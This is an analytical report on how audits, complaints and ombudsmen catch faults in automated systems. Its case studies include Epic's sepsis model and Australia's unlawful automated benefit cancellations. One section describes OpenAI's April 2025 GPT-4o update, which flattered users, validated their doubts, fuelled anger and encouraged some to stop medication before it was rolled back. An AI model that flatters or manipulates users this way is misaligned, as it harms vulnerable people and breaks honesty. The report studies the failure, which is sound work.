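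An audit can also miss problems that arise after launch, because it describes a system at the time of testing. A careful agency can repeat the audit whenever programmers alter the software, but if a new law or a shift in the population leaves the software unchanged, nobody may see a reason to test it again. The Australian government has had trouble with systems it changed or failed to update. People can complain for as long as a system is in use, which is why Dai and colleagues want them to be able to report problems at any time.

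The loss of human discretion is easy to miss because the software's accuracy may not change. Suppose an assessment tool is wrong in 5% of cases and staff correct four out of every five errors, so that 1% of people receive a wrong decision. If the agency stops staff from overriding the tool, that figure rises to 5%, but an auditor who checked the tool's outputs against the right answers would find the same error rate before and after. Assessors who use Australia's aged-care tool cannot override it. To find this kind of harm in advance, an auditor would have to examine how staff work with the tool, and many audits cover only the tool.

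Users' behaviour is probably the hardest thing to anticipate, particularly for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. Testers can try thousands of prompts, but they have to guess which ones matter.

A failure can belong in more than one row of the table, and the table is not an excuse for poor testing. Auditors miss some faults because no evidence exists yet, and others because they don't measure the right thing.

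### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

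OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. The new model generally did well on the company's standard datasets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

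None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The update had good results, but a few experts felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could tell something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the episode lasted about five days, while Dai and colleagues say about a week.

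Users' complaints seem to have mattered a lot. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the reversal followed widespread reports of excessive flattery and support for delusions. Dai and colleagues describe posts from people whom ChatGPT had encouraged to stop taking their medication. OpenAI says its staff were watching user feedback, among other things, that weekend, but does not disclose how much it relied on complaints versus internal data.

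Better testing could almost certainly have caught the problem, because OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and deciding that such behaviour could block a release. But someone had to know that the test was worth running. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. The company learned from complaints what to test for, and it can now run those tests before every launch.

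The kind of feedback companies collect matters as well as the amount. The update had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI thinks this helped cause the sycophancy by weakening another signal that had limited it. A thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer at the time, and a man who has just read that his business plan is brilliant will probably give one. A complaint takes more effort, usually comes after some reflection, and includes an explanation of what was wrong.

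The quick response also depended on favourable conditions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery affected many kinds of people, and screenshots of it were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) crudely aggregated reports. They contrast this with Reddit discussions of people who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, which prompted no comparably quick fix. That problem was harder to solve, so the difference may have little to do with how the complaints were aggregated. Even so, a fault that affects a few hundred benefit claimants is unlikely to go viral.

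OpenAI also had an easy remedy, because it could restore the old model without paying anyone or admitting that it had broken the law. An agency that has wrongly cut thousands of people's benefits has no such remedy, so the episode is better evidence that complaints can find faults than that they can make institutions fix them.

### A sepsis model that no patient could have complained about

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software, released a model to warn hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data did not cause the model's problems.

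Researchers measure a model like this by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers got 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

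Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little use. When the Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and discarded the scores the model gave after clinicians had acted, it performed much worse.

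The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight people to find one case. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research that put the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, at only 33%.

Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

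This case counts against relying on complaints. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would know that she had been very ill, but would have no reason to suspect that her score had failed to rise. Her doctors could see the number of false alarms and might have complained about it, but they could not have counted the missed cases from the bedside. The university's account attributes the discovery to a study of hospital records and mentions no complaint. Some clinicians may well have complained informally, but that would not have produced the 63% figure.

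The case supports pre-deployment audits less than it first appears to, though. Epic tested the model before most hospitals used it, and the results were misleading. The inspection that worked took place while the model was in use, so it was a police patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense. But a hospital could do the same inspection before launch, because the only thing it would lack is the model's scores, which it can generate by running the model silently on its own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

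Their own study tested the version Epic released in 2022. The new version did better than the original at all four health systems, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But when they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

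According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, about four years after the Michigan researchers published their results. Auditors, like ombudsmen, can correctly identify a fault without getting anyone to act on it.

### What reports alone cannot prove

The number of reports about a medical device can establish little by itself. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the system's first three years or so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports by late 2025, an increase from fewer than three a year to about 25.

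Reports described leaking spinal fluid and a punctured skull, and two patients who suffered strokes have sued. The company that now owns the device denies any causal link and argues that the reports show only that a surgeon was using it when something went wrong. This argument has some merit because Reuters gives no figures for how many operations surgeons performed with the device in each period, and the number may have grown quickly. Lawsuits can also encourage further reports. The FDA warns that people cannot use the reports alone to assign blame.

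But an increase this large is a good reason to investigate, particularly because testing before sale may have been light. Most AI devices in the United States do not have to undergo trials on patients, since manufacturers can point to an older device that the FDA has already authorised, even if it had no AI. Reuters described research linking 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for comparable devices. The useful next step would be for an auditor with access to hospital records to compare operations with and without the AI features.

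### California's proposal for collecting reports

After California's governor asked for advice on governing AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a government-run system for reporting harmful incidents. Reporting would be mandatory for AI developers and voluntary for users. Officials would pass each report to the agency that already has authority over the matter, so a report about a medical product, for example, would go to a health regulator. Legislators might not need to create a new AI regulator, and the reports would help them find gaps in existing law.

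This would be more useful than a public inbox because developers know things that users don't, such as when a model changed. It would also cost more than the comparison with active monitoring suggests. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on compulsory reporting of cyber incidents, although they expect the benefits to be far greater. If an agency collected reports but couldn't afford to read them, people would wrongly believe that someone was monitoring the systems.

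Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, well-defined set of harms so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones, then reviewing the reports regularly to decide whether to widen the set. This is sensible, but it could exclude harms nobody anticipated, and revealing those is the main attraction of reports. A list drawn up in early 2025 might easily have left out excessive flattery. A catch-all category for serious harms of any kind would reduce this risk, but it would also bring in more reports to sort through.

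They also suggest that the state could exempt developers from compulsory reporting if they test their products sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would reward testing, but it would also let testing replace reporting. OpenAI tested its April update in several ways and was mostly satisfied with the results. If those tests had qualified it for an exemption, it would not have had to report the failure they missed.

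## How often public bodies accept and carry out recommendations

A complaint can expose a fault that testing missed, but the people affected gain little unless the agency acts on it. Most of the figures that ombudsmen publish on how often agencies act are high. Australian agencies accept more than nine in ten of the recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's published investigations. They fully carry out a smaller share, though its size depends a lot on when the Ombudsman checks. Hardly anyone measures whether the changes last.

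### Promises and results in Australia

The first volume of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up series, published in September 2020, covered 61 recommendations from seven reports. Agencies had accepted 55 and at least partly implemented 54 of those, or 98%. The second volume, *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022), covered 77 recommendations. Agencies had accepted 73 and at least partly implemented 67 of those, or 92%.

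The second figure would be much lower if it counted only full implementation. Agencies had fully implemented fewer than half of the recommendations they accepted (32 of 73). They had partly implemented 35 and done nothing adequate about the other six.

| Follow-up volume | Accepted recommendations checked | At least partly implemented | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2020) | 55 | 54 (98%) | 40 of the 54 in six of the seven reports (74%) |
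| Second (2022) | 73 | 67 (92%) | 32 (44%) |
| Third (2024), finished reviews only | 44 | 44 (100%) | 36 (82%) |

The fall between the first two volumes probably has more to do with timing than with agencies' attitudes. The office began its first round of checks more than a year after publishing most of the reports. In the second round, agencies had a full 12 months to respond to only three of the ten reports, and less than four months to respond to two others. They were also dealing with COVID-19. An office can get a higher implementation rate by waiting longer before it checks. The Australian Federal Police had implemented none of eight recommendations about its use of telecommunications data by June 2021, a few months after the report, but all eight by October 2024.

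The third volume, published in December 2024, is harder to interpret. It covers 15 new reports containing 75 recommendations and 13 "suggestions", which the office makes about less serious problems. Agencies accepted 69 of the recommendations outright (92%), two in principle and three in part, and rejected one. They accepted all 13 suggestions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was monitoring 153 recommendations and suggestions, 66 of them left over from earlier reports, and judged that agencies had at least partly implemented 44 (29%). The rate was much higher for nine investigations where it had finished its review. Agencies had fully implemented 36 of the 44 recommendations from those investigations and partly implemented the other eight.

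Both 29% and 100% are poor estimates of how often agencies do what they agreed to do. The office was still assessing 62% of the items it was monitoring, so the 29% figure reflects its own backlog as well as slow agencies. The 100% figure is probably too high, because an office is more likely to close a review once little is left to do. Only two of the nine finished reviews concerned the 15 new reports. Those two reviews covered ten of the 88 new recommendations and suggestions, and agencies had fully implemented nine of the ten. It was too early to judge the other 78.

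Checking whether a public body has carried out recommendations can take years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Delays in processing of applications for Australian Citizenship by conferral* (2025) follows up an investigation from December 2017. By the time such a follow-up comes out, many of the officials who promised to act on the recommendations will have changed jobs.

A single complaint can lead to changes for a whole group of people, even if they take years. In February 2020 the office reported on a complaint about a man it called Mr C and the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme. The investigators looked beyond his case at how people in detention get disability support, especially when they are close to release. The agency accepted all five recommendations. By mid-2021 it had implemented two fully and two partly. By September 2024 it had implemented four fully and the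 fifth partly.

### Figures from the European Union and Scotland

The European Ombudsman takes complaints about EU institutions and, like its Australian counterpart, can only make recommendations. It closed 405 inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In 63.0% of them, the institution settled the matter or agreed to at least part of a solution. The office found maladministration in 4.2% and no maladministration in 18.3%, and in most of the rest it saw no reason to inquire further. In 2024, it closed 427 inquiries, of which 61.1% were settled and 8.0% ended in a finding of maladministration, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026).

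Findings of maladministration therefore fell by about half, from roughly 34 to 17. A new Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had taken office in February 2025 and put more emphasis on dialogue with the institutions. Officials may have been settling disputes before she needed to criticise them, or she may have been slower to criticise. With numbers this small, the drop could also be ordinary fluctuation. The outcome figures alone do not support any one of these explanations over the others.

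The office separately calculates its acceptance rate, the share of its proposals that received a positive reply. The rate was 72% for cases closed in 2024. Institutions accepted 89% of its proposed solutions to individual cases and 78% of its suggestions for improvement. Both figures are above the overall rate, so institutions must have accepted fewer than 72% of its formal recommendations, the only other kind of proposal. Sceptics of persuasion would predict roughly this result, although formal recommendations may also be harder to accept because officials have already settled the easier disputes.

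A positive reply shows that an institution has accepted a recommendation, but not that it has carried it out. The European Ombudsman warns that the rate describes one moment and may not capture long-term impact. It cites a 2016 inquiry into the European Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists. The office could not praise the Commission for adopting measures on such lobbying until 2025. The rate can also miss failures, because an institution that replies positively but does not follow through still counts as a success.

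Some settlements are substantial. The EU's asylum agency had released two of 76 documents about conditions in migration facilities in Cyprus. After an inquiry, it gave access to 64 more. This directly benefited the person who requested them, but the agency may not treat the next request more generously.

Completion rates can depend heavily on the cutoff date, as Scotland's figures show. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) made 511 recommendations in 2020–21, according to *The response from Scottish health boards to complaint investigations* (McBurnie, Williams and Coulter-Smith, 2023). Health bodies completed 49% of theirs by the SPSO's deadline and 91% within three months after it. The figures for all public services were almost the same, at 46% and 90%. The SPSO published no figures on outright non-compliance, so outsiders could not tell how many of the remaining recommendations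 were just late.

### Why high rates can mislead

Leaving out the recommendations that agencies refused raises the implementation rate. In a 2018 investigation of delays in checking sea cargo, the Commonwealth Ombudsman made ten recommendations to two Australian departments, which accepted five. The office then monitored only those five. Under this method, an agency that rejected half of an ombudsman's recommendations and carried out the rest would have an implementation rate of 100%. Counting every recommendation lowers the first volume's rate from 98% to 89% and the second volume's from 92% to 87%. The second volume's rate of full implementation falls from 44% to 42%.

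The rates also depend on which reports the office reviews. Anderson explains that neither of the first two volumes includes the office's 2017 and 2019 reports on the automated debt system at the centre of Robodebt. The government had paused the scheme in November 2019, so the office saw no point in a further review. That was a reasonable use of staff time, but it means the first two volumes' success rates exclude the office's best-known work on an automated system. The third volume's acceptance rate excludes recommendations made in investigations of individual complaints.

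"Implemented" can describe less than full compliance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman may record a recommendation as partially implemented if the agency is still working on it, has completed some elements, or accepted only part of it. If events have overtaken a recommendation, the office may decide that the agency met the recommendation's intention.

A dispute about abuse in the Australian military shows how much judgment this involves. A government taskforce had recommended that civilian authorities investigate and prosecute all alleged crimes of abuse by members of the military, with some exceptions. The Department of Defence would not automatically pass on a case if the complainant had chosen to go only to the military police, but it offered to help anyone who wanted an outside investigation. The Ombudsman, which was monitoring the taskforce's recommendations, acknowledged that this did not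 fully carry out the recommendation. It still accepted the department's approach as appropriate because the approach respected victims' wishes, and that may well have been the right decision.

Agencies supply most of the evidence about their own compliance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff check agencies' claims by requesting and examining documents, but a new manual doesn't show whether officials follow it. To find that out, the office would have to examine a sample of recent decisions, as an auditor would. This gap affects many recommendations, because 45 of the 77 in the second volume were about policies and procedures.

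Acceptance is also high partly because of how the office writes its recommendations. In 2020 it gave staff guidelines on making them clear, specific and measurable. It says it designs them to be reasonable because agencies are unlikely to accept unrealistic ones. This is sensible, and vague recommendations would probably achieve less, but it can also raise the acceptance rate without making agencies more willing to change.

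Finally, these figures have no comparison group. An agency under investigation has often also drawn attention from journalists, auditors or a court, and might have fixed the problem anyway. The office says one reason agencies hesitate to accept a recommendation is that other reviews are under way at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that following up makes a difference. When Anderson's staff sent agencies preliminary assessments for the second volume, some agencies did further work, and one set dates for recommendations it had previously only noted or partly accepted. Some of this work might have happened anyway. An ombudsman could test the effect of following up with fairly little effort by randomly choosing which recommendations to check after six months and which to leave until 18 months, then comparing how many recommendations in each group had been completed at 18 months.

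### From acceptance to lasting change

For a recommendation to produce a lasting change, the agency must accept it, implement it, and keep to the new practice. The share that get all the way is therefore the product of three rates:

lasting change = acceptance × implementation among those accepted × persistence among those implemented

The first two rates come from the Australian figures. No one publishes the third, the share of implemented changes still in effect after five years, so the table uses an assumed value of 80%.

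| Out of 100 recommendations | Rates from the second volume | Rates from the third volume |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies accept | 95 | 92 |
| Agencies fully implement | 42 | 75 |
| Still in effect after five years | 33 | 60 |

The figures in the second column are probably too low, because the office checked early and agencies later finished some of the work. Those in the third apply the implementation rate from finished reviews to everything, which probably makes them too high. The true rate may well lie between the two, but even the higher estimate is far below the acceptance rate of more than 90%.

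The result is sensitive to the persistence rate, the number we know least about. If only half of the changes last, the final row becomes 21 and 38. If agencies would have made a quarter of those lasting changes without any investigation, the ombudsman is responsible for about 16 and 28.

Even in these figures, an apology to one person counts the same as a new rule that affects thousands. In Mr D's case, only two of the six recommendations could have changed how the department treated anyone else.

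### How health boards respond to a recommendation

McBurnie and his co-authors' study offers some evidence about what happens inside an agency between acceptance and completion.

McBurnie and colleagues interviewed 22 people at three Scottish health boards, which run public healthcare in their regions, and seven at the SPSO. The health board group included directors, nurses with management duties and complaints staff. The researchers asked them about their dealings with the SPSO and what had changed after five upheld complaints against their own board.

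The researchers classified the answers using an existing list of five attitudes that organisations take towards an overseer. The two common attitudes were commitment and capitulation. Committed staff respected the SPSO and thought its findings helped them improve, while staff who capitulated complied without necessarily understanding or agreeing. Interviewees also described some clinicians as disengaged. The remaining attitudes, resistance and game-playing, did not feature prominently.

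Fear for the board's reputation was a major reason to comply. The SPSO cannot order a board to do anything, but it can report a refusal to the Scottish Parliament, which would bring bad press. One interviewee did not want to end up on the front page of the *Daily Record*, a Scottish newspaper. Another compared the ombudsman to the grim reaper. The researchers concluded that the SPSO's control over the boards was mainly coercive, which complicates Hertogh's contrast between cooperative ombudsmen and coercive courts.

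Hertogh's model of how agencies make decisions helps explain why compliance driven by fear may be superficial. Officials first work out what the overseer has decided, then what it implies for them, and then how to react. They can get stuck at each step, because the recommendation is unclear, it conflicts with a policy they are attached to, or they feel attacked. The Scottish interviews included examples of all three. Six people independently called recommendations "woolly". Clinicians disputed the medical advice behind some findings, and one manager asked how a board could deliver an improvement plan when its own clinicians rejected the criticism. Staff also complained that they could rarely discuss a case with the SPSO while it was investigating.

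Most of the changes interviewees remembered were small, and some people described the process as box-ticking. SPSO staff had noticed that they kept making the same recommendation to the same body. This is hard to reconcile with a completion rate of about 90%, unless many completed changes fade or never spread beyond the ward where the complaint arose. The SPSO had responded by specifying the outcome it wanted and letting boards decide how to achieve it, although the researchers found that its recommendations were still quite prescriptive.

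The study is small, and the boards had agreed to take part. Only one doctor took part, so the interviews cannot show how common disengagement is among doctors.

 

The SPSO interviews took place in November 2017, when a fairly new ombudsman was trying to work more closely with the boards. A few interviewees had already noticed an improvement. The research is better evidence of how compliance can go wrong than of how often it does.

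In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Linos and Pegram used statistical and qualitative methods to study what makes national human rights institutions effective. The United Nations has promoted these public bodies since 1993, and they now exist in almost 120 countries. The study found that formal safeguards for the institutions contributed a great deal to their effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and in countries changing their system of government. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build a broad base of support.

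This suggests that complaints may build support for an institution as well as supply information. People it has helped may defend it later, which would make it riskier for a government to ignore. Comparing countries also provides a baseline that a single ombudsman's statistics lack. But a government that chooses to grant an institution strong safeguards may already be more willing to listen to it. The finding about authoritarian governments makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Effectiveness is also broader than implementation, so the study does not show what share of recommendations agencies carry out.

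### Refusals that barely affect the averages

The European Commission's refusal to reconsider a request for a risk assessment report from X, the social media platform, would count as one rejected recommendation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create each year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The Commission received X's first report in September 2023. When a journalist asked to see it, the Commission refused, on the general presumption that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an investigation into whether X was complying with the Act.

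The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2024. X published a redacted version of the report, but in November 2025 Anjinho still recommended that the Commission itself examine the document and release as much as possible, perhaps including some of the redacted parts. The Commission did not do so. It replied that it could not itself judge whether the report contained commercially sensitive information, and that the journalist was pursuing a private interest.

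Anjinho rejected both arguments, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman regrets Commission’s handling of access request for X’s assessment* (2026). EU law on access to documents obliges the Commission to make that kind of judgment. Scrutinising very large platforms is also not only a private matter, because they can contribute to serious violations such as identity theft and sexual violence. She closed the case on 7 May 2026 and maintained her finding of maladministration, but the journalist still did not have the full report.

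Complying would have cost little, since the recommendation asked officials to read one document and decide what to release. The Commission may have worried more about its investigation, or about having to do the same for every other platform. Either way, an institution can resist a recommendation that is cheap to carry out if accepting it means giving up a legal position it expects to need again.

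The Commission has also resisted changes to its general practice. It took an average of 14.5 months to prepare draft decisions on whether companies could use dangerous chemicals, although the legal deadline is three months. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission review its procedures and promptly dismiss applications that lacked essential information, so that the applicants could no longer use the substances. The Commission did not address the first recommendation in its reply and did not accept the second.

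Agencies rejected outright only one of the 75 recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's third volume. It came from an investigation of people whom Home Affairs had put in immigration detention and later released because they were not in the country unlawfully. That rejection lowers the overall acceptance rate by just over one percentage point.

The British government's response to women who were told late about changes to their state pension age is a more extreme case. Ministers apologised for the delay but twice refused to pay compensation, and the dispute was still in court in October 2026. A generous count could even treat an apology without compensation as partial implementation. Suppose an ombudsman made 100 recommendations in a year, and agencies accepted 99 of them, each for a payment of £500, but refused one for £10.5 billion. The acceptance rate would be 99%, but complainants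 would receive £49,500, less than a thousandth of 1% of the money recommended.

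## One ombudsman and three automated government systems in Australia

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated three large automated systems since 2017, with less success than the acceptance rate of over 90% for its recommendations would suggest. The government kept running the Robodebt scheme after the Ombudsman's first report on it. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, software unlawfully cancelled unemployed people's benefits, but the department in charge had paused those cancellations before it told the Ombudsman. The Integrated Assessment Tool sets how much home care the government will fund for an older person, and assessors still cannot change a result they think is wrong.

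### Robodebt's legacy

The office's 2017 report did not stop Robodebt, which ran until the government paused it in November 2019. The 2019 report may have helped stop it, but the dates alone can't establish that.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt published its findings and 57 recommendations on 7 July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's statement that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Commission also pointed to poor design and to officials who suppressed concerns.

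These findings gave the Ombudsman a standard for judging later systems. One recommendation was that people should be able to seek review of an automated decision, get a plain-language explanation and look up the rules and algorithms behind it. Another was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. In October 2026, more than three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation in running its aged-care tool.

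The Commission's work also had the perverse effect of delaying one safeguard. In 2022 Parliament required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules to protect job seekers who use online services. It had to cover natural justice, human rights, privacy, accessibility, transparency and freedom from bias. The department drafted the rules and consulted on them during 2022 and 2023. After the Commission reported, the department postponed them so that they would match a government-wide approach to automated decisions, which was itself a response to the Commission. By August 2025 there were still no rules. The Ombudsman said the department could have issued them and revised them later if they turned out to be inconsistent with that approach.

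### One word in a statute

Australians who claim unemployment benefits must complete "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. A provider, which is an outside organisation under government contract, sets these tasks for most people. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018, someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. Three demerits lead to an interview with the provider, and five to an assessment by Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. If the agency decides that the person can meet the requirements, she enters the "Penalty Zone". She loses one week's payment for her first failure there and two weeks' payment for her second. A third failure ends the payment, and she must then wait four weeks and reapply.

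When the Ombudsman reported, the main payment ranged from A$715.10 a fortnight for someone with a partner to A$836.50 for some older single parents. Researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at about A$978 a fortnight. A person who loses this payment loses an income that was probably already too small.

Before April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment changed "must" to "may". The government's explanation gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. She might have no good excuse, but cancelling her payment would be excessive. Officials now had to consider whether a person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances.

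The software allowed for only the first question. A Services Australia official considered the person's excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded the failure. The system then immediately cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman found that officials had not considered the second question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies unlawfully made 985 cancellation decisions affecting 964 people.

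A human took part in each of these decisions, but the official's role ended one step too early, so a policy that merely required "a human in the loop" would have changed nothing. The 964 people are those whose cases nobody considered properly. Some of them might have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their cases, and nobody can now say how many.

### Seventeen months without detection

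DEWR believed the amendment it had requested would bring the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to that practice. Its policy team and its lawyers each relied on the other to notice the conflict between the new wording and the automated process. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the wording implied. The lawyers later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

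Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, while the bill was still in draft. It asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the two agencies met four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, that it understood no effects on Services Australia had been identified, and that they could revisit the matter if any were. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised it again, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

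Routine testing didn't reveal the problem. DEWR tested the software before each release to see whether it followed the department's "business rules", the instructions that programmers work from. Nobody had changed those rules, so the software could follow them and still make unlawful decisions. Services Australia had a quality check that looked for decisions without a basis in legislation, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations had one. The Ombudsman's own guide to automated decisions advises agencies to base their tests on the legislation and to keep testing throughout a system's life. This is stricter than repeating an audit whenever the law changes, because an auditor who accepts the agency's reading of the new law will repeat its mistake.

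Complaints don't seem to have exposed the fault either. A person whose payment had stopped would have noticed at once, but had no obvious way to learn that an official was supposed to ask a further question. Advocacy groups had warned about automation in the framework since 2018, and did so again when Parliament was considering the 2022 law. They were right in general but did not identify this error. Outside lawyers found it in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

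The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It formally asked for advice on the problem after nearly six weeks and received a draft in March 2024. The pause began on 4 July without a public announcement. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought it had no excuse for waiting once it had the draft advice. In his view, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk that the decisions were unlawful.

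### Other errors in the same system

The framework had other problems besides the missing discretion. Two programming errors, which staff found in 2020 and 2021, kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A fourth error had existed since 2018 and put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing them.

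In September 2024, DEWR identified a fifth error, which affected a different kind of cancellation. People who miss an obligation can lose their payment if they do not contact their provider within 28 days. The system counted from the wrong notice, which gave people two days less than they should have had.

This may turn out to be the largest problem. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimated that about 310,000 people unlawfully lost payments between 2020 and 2024 because they had too little time to reconnect, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Regulatory oversight and the delivery of mainstream income support* (2025). The figure comes from a campaigning organisation and may be too high, but if only a tenth of those cancellations were unlawful, they would still outnumber the 964 by more than 30 to one. The two figures measure different faults, although some press reports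 imply that the smaller is an undercount of the larger. The Ombudsman's first investigation concentrated on the fault the department had disclosed, so its most widely quoted number covers only that fault.

In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the whole computer system for DEWR. Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and said it could offer no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

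### How the Ombudsman became involved

DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about the cancellations on 27 November 2024, nearly five months after the pause, and the head of the department followed up on 4 December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a national welfare organisation, complained to the office. On 4 February 2025 the Ombudsman opened an investigation, formally on the office's own initiative. ACOSS (2025) described the investigation as a response to its complaint, but the Ombudsman's report gives more weight to the department's disclosure and also mentions press coverage of other failures.

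ACOSS complained because it had already learned about the cancellations. Its complaint may have made an investigation more likely, but the complaint did not reveal the fault, so it is poor evidence that complaints can find errors that testing misses. The case is better evidence that an organisation can complain effectively on behalf of people who don't know they have grounds to.

### What the first report asked for

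The Ombudsman published the first report on 6 August 2025, six months after opening the investigation. It concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law and made seven recommendations. DEWR accepted all of them, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

The agencies could accept some of these recommendations fairly easily. The first was that DEWR not resume the cancellations until it was satisfied that they would be lawful, and DEWR had stopped them 13 months earlier. Others were for a summary sheet on who does what when the agencies help draft legislation, and for annual training in administrative law. Two teams had misunderstood each other, so these measures are useful, but they would require little of the agencies.

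The recommendation to issue the overdue Digital Protections Framework was more demanding. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the report revealed for the first time that the department had failed to produce it. Another recommendation was that both agencies should plan how to find errors, assess how many people were affected and correct the errors, possibly by compensating whole groups instead of deciding each case separately. The last was that they should fix automated errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman promptly. The office argued that it should have been told about the cancellations in July 2024 because it has to handle the complaints such errors produce.

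In March 2025, a month after the investigation opened, DEWR also paused two other penalties: the loss of one or two weeks' payment for repeated failures, and the cancellation of payments for people who had lost a job through their own conduct. The investigation may have encouraged these pauses, but the department also had its own legal and technical reviews under way, and newspapers were reporting on the framework's faults. Any one of these might have been enough to prompt the department to act.

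### What the second report added

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had left questions of fairness for a second report. It expanded this part of the investigation in June 2025 and published *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) on 9 December. The report examined how the agencies had compensated people and how well DEWR supervised the providers.

It found that First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies had unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16% of the people using the employment service. From these percentages, a First Nations client was about four and a half times as likely as any other client to be among those affected:

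(46 ÷ 16) ÷ (54 ÷ 84) ≈ 4.5

The two percentages cover slightly different periods, and they can't show where the disparity arose. The software cancelled everyone's payment in the same way once an official recorded a third failure, so the disparity probably arose earlier, in who received demerits and who reached the Penalty Zone. Almost a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. No individual complaint could have revealed the disparity, but the Ombudsman could calculate it because the agencies had already identified everyone affected.

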